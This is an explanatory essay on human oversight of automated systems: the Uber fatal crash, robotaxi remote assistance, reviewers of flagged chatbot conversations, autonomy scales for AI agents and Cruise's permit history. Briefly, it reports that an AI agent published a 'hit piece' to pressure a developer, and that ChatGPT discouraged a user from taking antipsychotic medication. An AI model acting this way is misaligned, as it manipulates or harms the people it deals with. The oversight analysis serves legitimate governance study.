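- At 5.6 seconds, the car's sensors detected the woman about 350 feet away. The software labelled her a vehicle, a bicycle and "other" by turns. Each time the label changed, it ignored where she had been before, so it never predicted her path correctly.
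- At 1.2 seconds, the software determined that a collision was imminent. It then held back from braking for one second, a delay that Uber's engineers had built in to avoid reacting to false alarms and to let the operator take control.
- At about one second, the operator looked up.
- At 0.02 seconds, she began to steer. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour when it hit the woman.

An attentive driver would probably have prevented the death. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and from then on the woman was where a driver would normally look. Full braking at any time in the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car before it reached her, but the operator didn't notice her.

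She had completed a three-week training course, supervised the car on that route 73 times and earned an award for her performance. As far as the investigators could tell, she was not tired. But she looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Five months earlier, the company had removed the second operator from its cars.

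The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop checking a system that seldom fails. The investigators noted that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so better software can make its supervisor less effective. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and its supervisor catches 99 per cent of them, leaving ten uncaught mistakes per million miles. If engineers cut the car's mistakes to a tenth, but the supervisor relaxes and catches only 80 per cent, the uncaught mistakes double to 20 per million miles.

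Uber treated the operator as a reason to weaken other protections. It switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Bainbridge's rule for fast failures fits this case because a second was long enough for a machine to brake but too short for a distracted person to work out what was happening.

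When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it left the Volvo system on and put two operators in each car. New cameras sent an alert when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and the company limited time in that seat to four hours per shift. These changes make an operator more likely to notice danger, but employing two people per car would defeat the commercial purpose of a robotaxi.

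### Drivers who have to take over

The Uber operator could respond when the system prompted her. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car alerted her that the automation was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. Level 3 systems depend on this kind of response because they let the driver stop watching the road until the car gives an alert.

Three seconds is fairly quick for a driver to take back control from an automated car. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 200 feet in the shorter time and half a mile in the longer. The slowest times may overstate the risk in an emergency. In *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), Bo Zhang and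 colleagues analysed 129 studies and found that drivers responded faster in urgent situations, but more slowly if they had been holding a device or looking away from the road.

Both findings concern how soon a driver acts, but she may act before she understands what is happening. She can grab the wheel within two seconds and still steer into a car she hasn't seen. Simulator volunteers also know they are in an experiment and can't be hurt. A safe car has to allow for the slowest drivers on an ordinary trip, or stop by itself when nobody responds.

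With a Level 2 feature, the driver often gets no prompt, because the system may not recognise the danger. In a 2022 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 53 per cent of regular users of General Motors' Super Cruise and 42 per cent of regular users of Tesla's Autopilot said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, although neither system made them so.

In 2024 the institute reported a month-long study of 14 volunteers who drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot and triggered nearly 3,900 warnings to pay attention. As the drivers learned how the warnings worked, they responded quickly enough to keep them from escalating. But some also looked away more and took both hands off the wheel more often. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a driver can learn to satisfy the monitoring system without supervising the car. This is harder to do with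 a camera that tracks the driver's eyes than with a steering-wheel sensor, though the camera can't detect whether the driver is thinking about the road.

### How remote assistance works

Robotaxi companies avoid the problem of attention by not asking anyone to watch. Suppose a van has stopped in a robotaxi's lane with its hazard lights flashing, and the software can't tell whether it is parked or about to move. The exchange goes roughly like this:

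- The car slows or stops and sends a question to an assistance centre, with images from its cameras.
- An assistant looks at the scene and answers the question or suggests a way around.
- The driving software compares the advice with what its sensors detect, then follows it or rejects it.
- The car does the steering and braking itself, and the assistant moves on to another request.

Waymo said in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars. About half were in Arizona and Michigan and the other half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that only an American team that handles crashes and other incidents could move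 a stopped vehicle.

Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their remote workers intervene, and all seven refused to say. Waymo's staffing figures do set an upper limit on how much help its workers can give. With seventy of them on duty at all times, they provide 705,600 minutes of work a week, while the company's cars drive more than four million miles and give more than 400,000 rides. If the workers were never idle, they could give an average of no more than about 1.8 minutes of help per ride, or one minute for every 5.7 miles. The true amount must be lower, because some workers are waiting for requests and others are dealing with crashes.

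*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, argues that frequent help from remote workers would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. Whether it does depends on what the help is for. A car that often asks for confirmation of choices it got right needs people less than one that rarely asks but would otherwise have hit something. Regulators should therefore ask for the number of requests and how often the remote worker's answer changed what the car did. They need these figures most for Tesla, which told the senator that its remote workers can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour.

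Markey's staff also worry about *latency*, the delay in the connection. Waymo's median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for its foreign ones. May Mobility, another company in the inquiry, reported a worst case of 500 milliseconds, and Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. At 25 miles per hour, a car travels about nine feet in 250 milliseconds, which matters to someone steering it remotely. The delay matters much less when an assistant is answering a query from a stationary car, since the assistant probably needs several seconds to look and think.

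A wrong answer is a bigger danger. The companies assured Markey that their software would ignore unsafe advice, but in January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin passed a stopped school bus after an assistant wrongly told it that the bus's signals weren't active. Software can reject advice to drive through a wall because its sensors detect the wall. But it requests help only when it can't resolve a situation itself, so it is much less able to reject a wrong answer to that request.

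Markey's staff ask whether the assistant in that case lacked an American driving licence or saw an outdated picture. It is reasonable to be concerned that half of Waymo's assistants hold only a foreign licence, but this assistant was in Michigan, so the case is little evidence that overseas staff caused the problem. The car had stopped and there was time to look, yet the assistant still misjudged the scene. For a question as important as whether children may be crossing, the company could require a second person to agree before the car moves. Markey's office announced plans for a bill on remote workers' location and qualifications, connection delays and what companies must report, but none of these directly covers how accurate the assistants' answers are.

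### The San Francisco power cut

A few assistants can help many cars on request only if the requests come at different times. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and each needs one minute of help every two hours. That is 1,000 minutes of work every 120 minutes, enough to keep about eight assistants busy. The company needs a few more than eight because requests don't arrive evenly. If they come at random and vary in length, cars would wait more than a minute on average with nine assistants, but about three seconds with 12.

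Now suppose something makes all 1,000 cars send requests for help within ten minutes. The company would need 100 assistants to keep up. With only 12, it would take 83 minutes to answer every request, and some cars would stand in the road for more than an hour.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars stopped at intersections and in traffic lanes, and the company suspended its service until the next day. Waymo said afterwards that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes sent a request for a human assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

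In this case, human oversight contributed to the hazard. Waymo had adopted the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars, and each one was sensible on its own. In response to the power cut, Waymo made its cars more autonomous by giving them information about outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively.

That was probably the right correction for dark traffic lights, where a simple rule applies. It won't help when something else leaves a whole fleet needing assistance, such as an earthquake, a flood or a failure of the mobile network that carries the requests. A ratio of 43 cars to one assistant is a poor guide to how a company will cope on such a day. Before allowing a larger fleet, a city could require a drill in which a large share of the cars request help at the same time, and set a maximum time for the last one to clear the road.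 The company could pass by hiring more staff or by building cars that can leave the traffic lane without help.

### People who read flagged conversations

A chatbot company faces the same staffing problem on a much larger scale. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is 1.2 million people a week. Giving each of them ten minutes of a reviewer's time would take 200,000 hours, or 5,000 reviewers working 40 hours a week. Only about 1,200 reviewers would be on duty at any moment, so a distressing news event could create a backlog, as the power cut did.

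Five thousand reviewers would be expensive but possible for a company with hundreds of millions of users. They would still depend on software to identify which conversations to read. A *classifier*, a program trained on labelled examples, gives each message or conversation a score for how likely it is to show a particular danger. The company chooses a threshold, and a score above it triggers a response. The chatbot might show a helpline number, a more cautious model might take over, or the conversation might go to a reviewer.

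A lower threshold catches more people in danger, but it also flags more who are writing a novel, quoting a song or worrying about a friend. Raising it reduces these false alarms but misses the user who writes only that her family won't have to worry about her much longer. The detector described earlier, which finds 90 per cent of the people at risk but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everybody else, would flag about 1.1 million people who showed real signs of danger and 8 million who did not. At ten minutes each, checking them would now require nearly 38,000 reviewers, who would spend almost nine-tenths of their time on false alarms.

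A company could instead give each case a minute or two, but reviewers in a hurry supervise poorly. Ben Green of the University of Michigan made this point about the people who review automated bans on Gmail accounts, who he said "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). Reviewers who see about seven false alarms for every real one may also come to expect a false alarm, much as a driver comes to expect that the car will work safely without help.

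A reviewer who has read the conversation has few ways to help. She can't see the user, may not know where he lives and usually steps in after the chatbot has sent the reply that mattered. She can offer him a crisis service or alert somebody nearer, such as the police or, if the user is a teenager, a parent with a linked account. An accurate alert could save a life, because a parent can sit with a child, remove pills from the house and call a doctor, but it could also expose a girl to the person she is afraid of.

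Police can reach someone who has no linked relative, but their arrival may frighten a person in crisis or make a confrontation more likely. In August 2025 OpenAI said that it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. It allowed referrals when a reviewer found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to other people. That distinction is defensible, since a potential victim hasn't consented to the risk, but it may leave an adult who plans to hurt only himself with no response except the chatbot's.

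Wrongly alerting parents or police is harder to undo than showing someone a helpline number they didn't need. If reviewers wrongly confirmed only 2 per cent of the 8 million false alarms, and each confirmation led to an alert, companies would send 160,000 mistaken alerts a week. Companies should therefore reserve alerts for signs of immediate danger, which are much rarer than signs of planning or intent.

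The 8 million people would also lose some privacy even if no alert went out, because a stranger would have read something they told a machine in confidence. They make up only 1 per cent of users, but the prospect of being read could stop others from confiding. A company can reduce these harms by letting software handle the milder cases, removing names before a reviewer reads anything and telling users plainly what triggers a review. It can also check its safeguards on a sample of past conversations, with the users' consent. Such a review can't rescue the people in the sample, but it doesn't have to be fast, and one correction can improve replies to everyone.

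### Control without someone at the controls

A person in the driver's seat may control nothing in practice, which raises the question of what real control requires. The phrase *meaningful human control* comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments endorsed it before anyone had defined it precisely. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed a definition based on theories of moral responsibility. They argue that being "in the loop" isn't enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on has no real control over the result. Under their definition, a system must meet two conditions.

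They call the first condition *tracking*. The system's behaviour must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and keep doing so when the facts change. Their example of failure is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow in the background. It gave correct answers until someone showed it a husky in the snow. Waymo's school-bus fault was a similar failure. The software responded to a real reason, that a car shouldn't block a bus, but not to the more important one, that children might be crossing. A sycophantic chatbot also fails, because it responds to the user's approval even when that conflicts with the user's interests.

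The other condition, *tracing*, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others can justly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail even when everyone means well. Programmers may know a machine's limits but assume that the commander will allow for them, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the machine. Something close to this happened in Tempe, where Uber's engineers designed the software to leave the emergency to the operator, and the operator behaved as though the car could drive safely without her.

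By this definition, a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel could be under meaningful human control, while a car with an inattentive supervisor might not be. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car unable to deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists could stay under control, even without better software, if it had separate lanes. Keeping robotaxis off streets with school-bus stops while children are getting on and off would follow the same logic.

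The definition is more useful for finding what went wrong than for deciding whether to issue a permit. Someone has to decide which reasons are relevant and how reliably the system must respond to them, and the two philosophers accept that people may disagree about both. They also accept that a system under meaningful human control can do wrong if the people whose reasons it follows want something wrong. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) describes the purpose of such control as avoiding situations in which no moral agent is responsible. A system could achieve this without preventing crashes, and vice versa.

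### What Article 14 covers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the best-known legal requirement for human oversight, requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it in a safe state. Providers must also help overseers stay aware that people tend to trust machines too much. Article 14 doesn't separately require that overseers have enough time to notice a problem and act.

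Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to cars, so a robotaxi company doesn't break the Act merely because nobody is watching its car. Article 2 exempts vehicles covered by the EU's vehicle-approval laws from most of the Act's requirements. But when the European Commission writes rules under those laws for AI that serves as a safety component, it must take Article 14 into account, so the article may still influence what carmakers have to do.

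Ordinary chatbots are outside Article 14 for a different reason. Apart from certain regulated products, the Act classes systems as high-risk according to their use. The listed uses include marking exams, choosing job applicants and judging creditworthiness, but not friendship or emotional support. Article 14 therefore requires human oversight of an employer's chatbot that ranks applicants, but not of a companion chatbot that talks every night with a suicidal man. The companion's provider must still follow the Act's rules on disclosure and manipulation.

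Green's research is a reason for caution about extending Article 14 to both. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee the algorithms governments use, and concluded that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them. He argues that such policies can make matters worse by creating a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm because an official will check its results, and afterwards neither the agency nor the seller has to answer for the flaws.

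Green studied government decisions about people, where an official often has hours or days, so his evidence doesn't apply exactly to cars and chatbots. A driver has much less time, which makes the problem worse, but a remote assistant helping a stationary car has a clearer task than someone judging whether a defendant will reoffend. Green objects to counting a supervisor as a safeguard before anyone has tested whether she can do the job. This doesn't show that removing the supervisor would be safer. Without an operator, the Uber car would still have hit the woman, and on other trips operators did prevent harm.

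He proposes *institutional oversight* instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of human supervision works. The public would review the case before the agency could go ahead. For robotaxis, this would mean testing remote assistants on recorded scenes, including stopped school buses, and publishing how often they answer correctly and how long they take. A chatbot company could mix staged conversations into its reviewers' queue and count how many dangerous ones the reviewers miss. Bainbridge warned against making a machine fail more often to keep its operator alert, because the operator would stop trusting it. Recorded scenes and staged conversations avoid that problem because they test the supervisors without adding faults to the system.

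## Scales of autonomy and what they can decide

Testing supervisors can show whether a form of oversight works, but someone still has to decide how much oversight a system needs. The debate over full autonomy is about whether to ban or allow it. A scale of autonomy adds options in between, such as letting an agent search the web freely but requiring approval before it spends money. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that without gradations, regulators may apply one standard to very different systems, which would burden the harmless ones and leave gaps in oversight of the dangerous ones.

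In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a ten-level scale of autonomy for the remote control of undersea machines. At the bottom, a person does everything. Further up, the computer lists options, then recommends one, then carries it out if the person approves. Higher still, it acts unless the person objects in time, and at the top it decides everything and may not report what it did. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) traces the tradition of such scales to this one and cites SAE International's levels for cars as proof that regulation can be based on a scale.

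### Three scales for AI agents

Feng and colleagues base their scale on the user's role. They illustrate every level with the same agent, which can browse the web, run code and write documents, and the same request, for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy. Only the division of work between user and agent changes.

| Level | User's role | What happens | How the user can intervene |
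|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the research; the agent suggests search terms and summarises pages | The user has full control throughout |
| 2 | Collaborator | They agree on a plan and divide the tasks | Edit the agent's work or take it over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the research, and asks the user which areas to explore | Comment, pause or request changes |
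| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password or a sign-off | Approve or refuse |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report | Read the logs or switch the agent off |

They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, except when the agent is confined to a closed environment or the task is so complex that a user's involvement would add mistakes. They also acknowledge that a bored user at level 4 may approve whatever the agent proposes.

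In their case against full autonomy, Mitchell and colleagues instead define five levels by the program's code. They mark the levels with zero to four stars and give each a line of sample code, so an engineer can work out a system's level without watching anyone use it. Feng and colleagues accept that inspecting code takes little effort, but point out that it doesn't capture how the agent and its user interact.

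Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the driving levels to AI agents in general. They replace the driver with a "principal", the person or group that directs the system:

- At A.0, the system does only what the principal dictates.
- At A.1, it automates a single task.
- At A.2, it automates several tasks, but the principal must be ready to take control at any time.
- At A.3, it does most tasks alone and relies on the principal for critical decisions.
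- At A.4, it does everything alone in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it outside them.
- At A.5, it does everything without oversight.

They consider A.5 undesirable unless the system's abilities are very limited, its goals are reliably aligned with people's and its effects can't spread. Their "agentic profile" scores a system's autonomy along with its efficacy, the complexity of its goals and the range of tasks it can do. *Nature* published a version in August 2026 as *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance* (2026). As 凤凰网's *Google DeepMind团队Nature发文* (2026) explains, using the word "agent" for both a program that places pieces on a simulated board and one that can make payments hides the difference between them.

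### What a system can do and what it may do

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work at the oil company ExxonMobil, distinguish what the company's AI agents can do from what they are allowed to do. An employee may likewise be able to sign a contract but still need a manager's permission. The researchers give each system one level for ability, from C1 to C5, and another for permitted autonomy, from A1 to A5. At A1 a person calls on the agent for a single task. At A2 it only advises, at A3 it acts under supervision, and at A4 people set its goals and limits but don't approve each step. At A5 people set only policies.

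A system's ability sets the upper limit on its autonomy level. Reviewers then choose a lower level if the risk is unacceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the company shouldn't deploy the system as it stands. Feng and colleagues had already argued that developers choose a system's autonomy separately from its ability, and Zheng and colleagues add a procedure for making that choice.

They describe two systems that the company limits to one level of autonomy below what they can handle. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could do this unsupervised, at A4, but a badly chosen repair could corrupt other data, so a person monitors it and approves the important steps. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of A3, but the company lets it only advise. People can check the first system's results against the original data and reverse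 its repairs, but nobody can easily undo installing the wrong equipment at the bottom of a well.

Because the two ratings are separate, ExxonMobil can raise a system's permitted level as it gains confidence, or lower it after a problem, without reassessing what the system can do. But the company decides for itself how much risk to accept, which is reasonable for its own data and less so for a robotaxi or a chatbot, where most of the risk falls on people outside the company that runs it.

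### A robotaxi and two chatbots on the same scales

Suppose a homework chatbot explains schoolwork and forgets each conversation when it ends, while a companion chatbot always plays the same character and keeps notes about its user. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated Waymo's car and ChatGPT-3.5. The other placements below apply the published definitions.

| Scale | Robotaxi | Homework chatbot | Companion chatbot with memory |
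|---|---|---|---|
| User's role (Feng and colleagues) | Observer (5), or approver (4) if the remote assistant counts as a user | Operator (1) | Operator (1) |
| Model's control of the program (Mitchell and colleagues) | Three stars, by analogy | Zero stars, or two if it chooses its own tools | Zero stars, or two if it chooses what to store |
| Levels adapted from cars (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | A.4 | A.2, or A.4 if the company is the principal | A.2, or A.4 if the company is the principal |
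| Permitted autonomy (Zheng and colleagues) | A4 | A2 | A2 |

Three of the four scales put the robotaxi above both chatbots. The fourth, the levels adapted from cars, does too unless the company counts as the principal, in which case all three systems are at A.4. None of the scales reliably separates the homework chatbot from the companion. The companion may reach two stars on Mitchell and colleagues' scale if the model decides what to save about the user, but it gets none if the software adds those notes automatically, even though the user might notice no difference.

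Much of the remaining disagreement is about whose supervision counts. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the original request. In a robotaxi, that is the passenger, who can do little except request a stop. The remote assistant who responds to the car's requests for guidance, however, acts much like an approver. With a chatbot, the person typing is involved at every turn, while the company reviews almost nothing before the reply is sent.

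*Recursive Governance* (2026) instead measures how closely an organisation supervises its AI. Its scale runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. Most public chatbots would score 5, so the same companion chatbot is at the top of this scale and at the bottom of another five-level scale.

*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) objects that Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as interface design for particular tasks and leave out sustained, self-directed behaviour. The objection matters for companion chatbots because a nightly conversation has no task to complete, and an app that sends the first message does so without being asked.

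### Whether a higher level means more risk

A regulator could not control risk simply by setting a maximum level of autonomy, because risk does not always rise with autonomy. The man whom ChatGPT discouraged from taking his antipsychotic, for example, was the system's operator by Feng and colleagues' definition. He started the exchanges and could have closed the application at any time, so he was formally in charge throughout.

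The scales miss this kind of harm because they are based on actions and approvals. Even in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's "mediated" category, a chatbot counts as changing nothing until people act on its words. With a companion chatbot, a change in the user's beliefs or attachments can itself be the harm, before the user does anything.

Zheng and colleagues recognise that advice can "indirectly degrade human decisions", but rely on a human reviewer to catch a flawed recommendation. At ExxonMobil the reviewer is a trained engineer. A frightened 15-year-old asking a chatbot whether her friends hate her is much less able to catch a bad answer.

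Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, add a second scale for a system's reach, with five levels of agency defined by what the system can perceive and affect. The lowest level includes a model that only drafts text from the material it receives, and the highest includes one that makes payments or submits final documents. They argue that a system can safely have a great deal of autonomy if it can only read. That is sensible for their example, an agent that scans new laws and writes briefings for officials, who can check them. But the second scale doesn't solve the problem by itself, because a companion chatbot that doesn't alter any official records either can still leave its user with a false belief that lasts for months.

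Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy score could partly correct for this. A system in a mediated environment gets a 2 if its effects are limited and a 3 if they are substantial and lasting. A physical machine with limited effects also gets a 3. A chatbot that sustains a delusion should arguably get a 3, but only if the scorer treats the user's mind as part of the environment.

With cars, a higher level of automation can mean less risk. If a driving system makes *m* dangerous mistakes per million miles and a supervisor catches a share *c* of them, then *m*(1 − *c*) remain. Suppose a Level 2 system makes 1,000 mistakes over that distance and its driver catches 97 per cent, leaving 30. A Level 4 car that makes 10 mistakes has nobody to catch them, but 10 is still fewer than 30. If the company removed the driver from the Level 2 car, all 1,000 mistakes would remain. The level shows whether anyone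 is there to catch mistakes, but not how many the system makes or how many that person misses.

These numbers are invented. A real comparison would require crash rates for each level on similar roads, which are hard to calculate because few companies publish their mileage. But the evidence on inattentive drivers makes the pattern plausible. It is also a reason to be wary of A.2 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, which depends on a person staying ready to take control at any moment.

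Levels are a better guide to the risk from agents that act over long periods with little supervision. In February 2026 a software developer, Scott Shambaugh, said that an AI agent had published a "hit piece" about him to make him accept its changes to a shared project. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI ‘agents’* (2026), somebody who claimed to own the agent said they had given it only general instructions. If that account is true, the owner was close to an observer, and a requirement to approve each post might have prevented the attack. But even for these agents, one level can make little difference. Feng and colleagues conclude that an agent that can earn money on its own carries similar risks to one that needs a single click of approval first.

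### The level as one input among several

Defenders of scales can reply that a level should be only one input in assessing risk, along with how severe the harm could be, whether it could be reversed and how vulnerable the user is. Several frameworks from 2026 combine these inputs, though in different ways.

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for drug development and clinical trials, starts with a base score that rises over ten levels of autonomy. It then multiplies that score by factors for reversibility, transparency and the possible effect on patients. If each factor ranged from 1 to 2, a chatbot with a base score of 2 and the highest value for all three would score 16. A scheduling program with a base score of 9 and the lowest value for all three would score 9, so the less autonomous system would get the stricter treatment.

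Liu and colleagues prefer a rule under which low ratings cannot offset a high one. Their ARC framework rates a system as low, medium or high on twelve dimensions, and a single "high" puts it in the top tier, which requires measures such as outside validation. A companion chatbot would be in that tier because long-term memory counts as high, and the homework chatbot would be there too because a public-facing system's potential reach also counts as high. The framework is meant for systems that organisations build for their own use, which helps explain why it separates consumer products poorly. The user's role hardly affects the outcome, since a fully autonomous system already gets a "high" for its lack of oversight.

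Safin and Balta point out that whether an action can be reversed depends on the action itself, not on who approved it. A manager's signature doesn't make a mistaken payment easier to recover. A company can make some actions reversible by having the agent save a draft that a person reviews before it becomes final. Chatbots have no good equivalent, because a correction can't guarantee that users stop believing what they have already read.

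The defenders are right that these additions improve on an autonomy level alone, but the frameworks still omit the most important input for chatbots, which is influence on the user. *Recursive Governance* scores impact separately from autonomy but counts only financial and operational harm, so a companion chatbot would probably score near the bottom for impact. ARC has no dimension for influence on the user. *VITAL* comes closest because it includes the effect on patients. A version for chatbots could score how strongly a product encourages attachment, how often it agrees with false beliefs and whether its users include children.

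An agent's level is still useful for deciding what to test. Feng and colleagues suggest that evaluators focus on long-term planning in agents at levels 4 and 5 and, at levels 2 and 3, on whether the agent consults its user at the right moments. For an operator-level chatbot, the equivalent test would be whether the operator can recognise a bad reply.

### Certificates and their effect so far

Feng and colleagues want an outside body to certify an agent's level of autonomy. An *autonomy certificate* would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit a working copy and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at that level and no higher. The outside body, which could be a government institute, a non-profit or a company, would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate.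 A new tool or environment would require a renewal, though minor changes could be renewed more quickly. Feng and colleagues compare the scheme to the security certificates that websites use.

They also propose a way to measure an agent's level. Testers first give the agent a set of tasks with no help. If it fails to reach a chosen pass mark, they repeat the tasks with approvals, then with advice and so on, until it passes. If the pass mark were 80 per cent, an agent that completes 60 per cent of its tasks alone and 85 per cent with approvals would be at level 4.

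This test measures how much help an agent needs, not how much supervision it will get. An incompetent agent would need a great deal of help to pass, so it would receive a low autonomy level even if its developer planned to run it unsupervised. That undermines Feng and colleagues' separation of autonomy from ability. An evaluator could avoid the problem by also checking which actions the agent can take when nobody responds.

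An autonomy certificate can also be accurate while the system is dangerous. Waymo's August 2025 software release led its cars to drive past stopped school buses, but it didn't change how much supervision they had, so their autonomy level would have stayed the same. School districts already knew that nobody was driving the cars, and would have learned nothing more from a certificate.

There is little sign yet that certificates or levels have changed how companies run AI agents. Leon Staufer of the University of Cambridge and colleagues examined 30 agents available by December 2025 for the AI Agent Index, Free Malaysia Today reports. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and for 23 there was no information about outside testing. The index covers only the first months after Feng and colleagues' proposal, and some developers may test without publishing the results.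 Singapore's voluntary framework of January 2026 emphasises agents' access to sensitive data and their power to change their surroundings, according to HackerNoon's *Agentic AI Governance Frameworks 2026* (2026).

ExxonMobil's two systems are the clearest case of a company using levels to restrict what it deploys. But the evidence comes from the company's own staff, and they don't report whether the restrictions prevented any errors. The company could test this with the data-repair system, whose actions are reversible, by running it at A3 and at A4 on copies of the same data and counting the bad repairs that got through at each level.

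## Permission to drive without a human, granted by stages

ExxonMobil sets its own agents' permissions, but a robotaxi's mistakes can injure strangers, so there is a good case for a public authority to decide what a robotaxi is allowed to do. The authority first allows a trial with a few cars on a few streets. If the results are good, it allows more cars, a wider area or longer hours. The company reports crashes and other failures throughout, and the authority can move it back a stage or stop it altogether.

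Granting permission in stages limits how much harm a bad system can do before anyone finds out. Suppose a driving system causes ten times as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers, or about 38 per million miles by Waymo's benchmark. It would cause about two in a 50,000-mile trial, but about 150 a week in a fleet that drives four million miles a week, as Waymo's does.

### Cruise's progress through California's permits

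In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company's cars may drive on public roads without a human, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry paying passengers. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, took eight years to get from the first stage of permission to the last.

| Date | Permission | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
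| 2015 | DMV permit to test | A safety driver at the wheel |
| October 2020 | DMV permit to test without a driver | Five cars, on certain San Francisco streets with limits up to 30 mph |
| September 2021 | DMV permit for commercial service | Parts of the city, 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., up to 30 mph |
| June 2022 | CPUC permit to charge for driverless rides | About 30 cars, at night |
| August 2023 | CPUC permit for paid rides across the city at all hours | No limit on the number of cars |

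San Francisco had opposed the last step, but the decision belonged to the state. The city had asked the CPUC to make the companies meet safety requirements before they expanded, according to its *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). About a week after the CPUC's vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night, and Cruise agreed.

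### What the pedestrian crash led to

At about 9.30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman on a San Francisco crossing and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Its software didn't detect that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. Pulling over is normally a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition, but here it made the crash much worse.

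Cruise's staff spoke to three regulators the next day. According to the suspension order by California DMV (2023), Cruise showed the department a video that ended when the car first stopped, and didn't mention that the car had moved again. The department learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. A declaration published by CPUC (2023) describes a phone call in which Cruise said only that the car had stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance. The commission received the full video on 19 October.

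Cruise tried to show NHTSA, the federal regulator, a video that included the dragging, but that part failed to play. Cruise sent the agency a copy the same day. But its written report left out the dragging, as did a second report ten days after the crash. These details come from *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California.

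On 24 October the DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits after finding that the cars weren't safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date and left the permit for testing with a safety driver in force, so Cruise could again test only with a safety driver, as in 2015. Its driverless cars had stayed on the road for 22 days after the crash, including 11 after the department received the full video.

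The penalties were small for a company of that size:

- The CPUC fined Cruise $112,500, its maximum, which Claims Journal (2024) breaks down as $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which the company withheld information.
- NHTSA imposed a penalty of $1.5 million, and Newsday reports that Cruise also recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software.
- Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine for the false report and accepted a three-year agreement under which prosecutors could revive the charge if it broke the terms.

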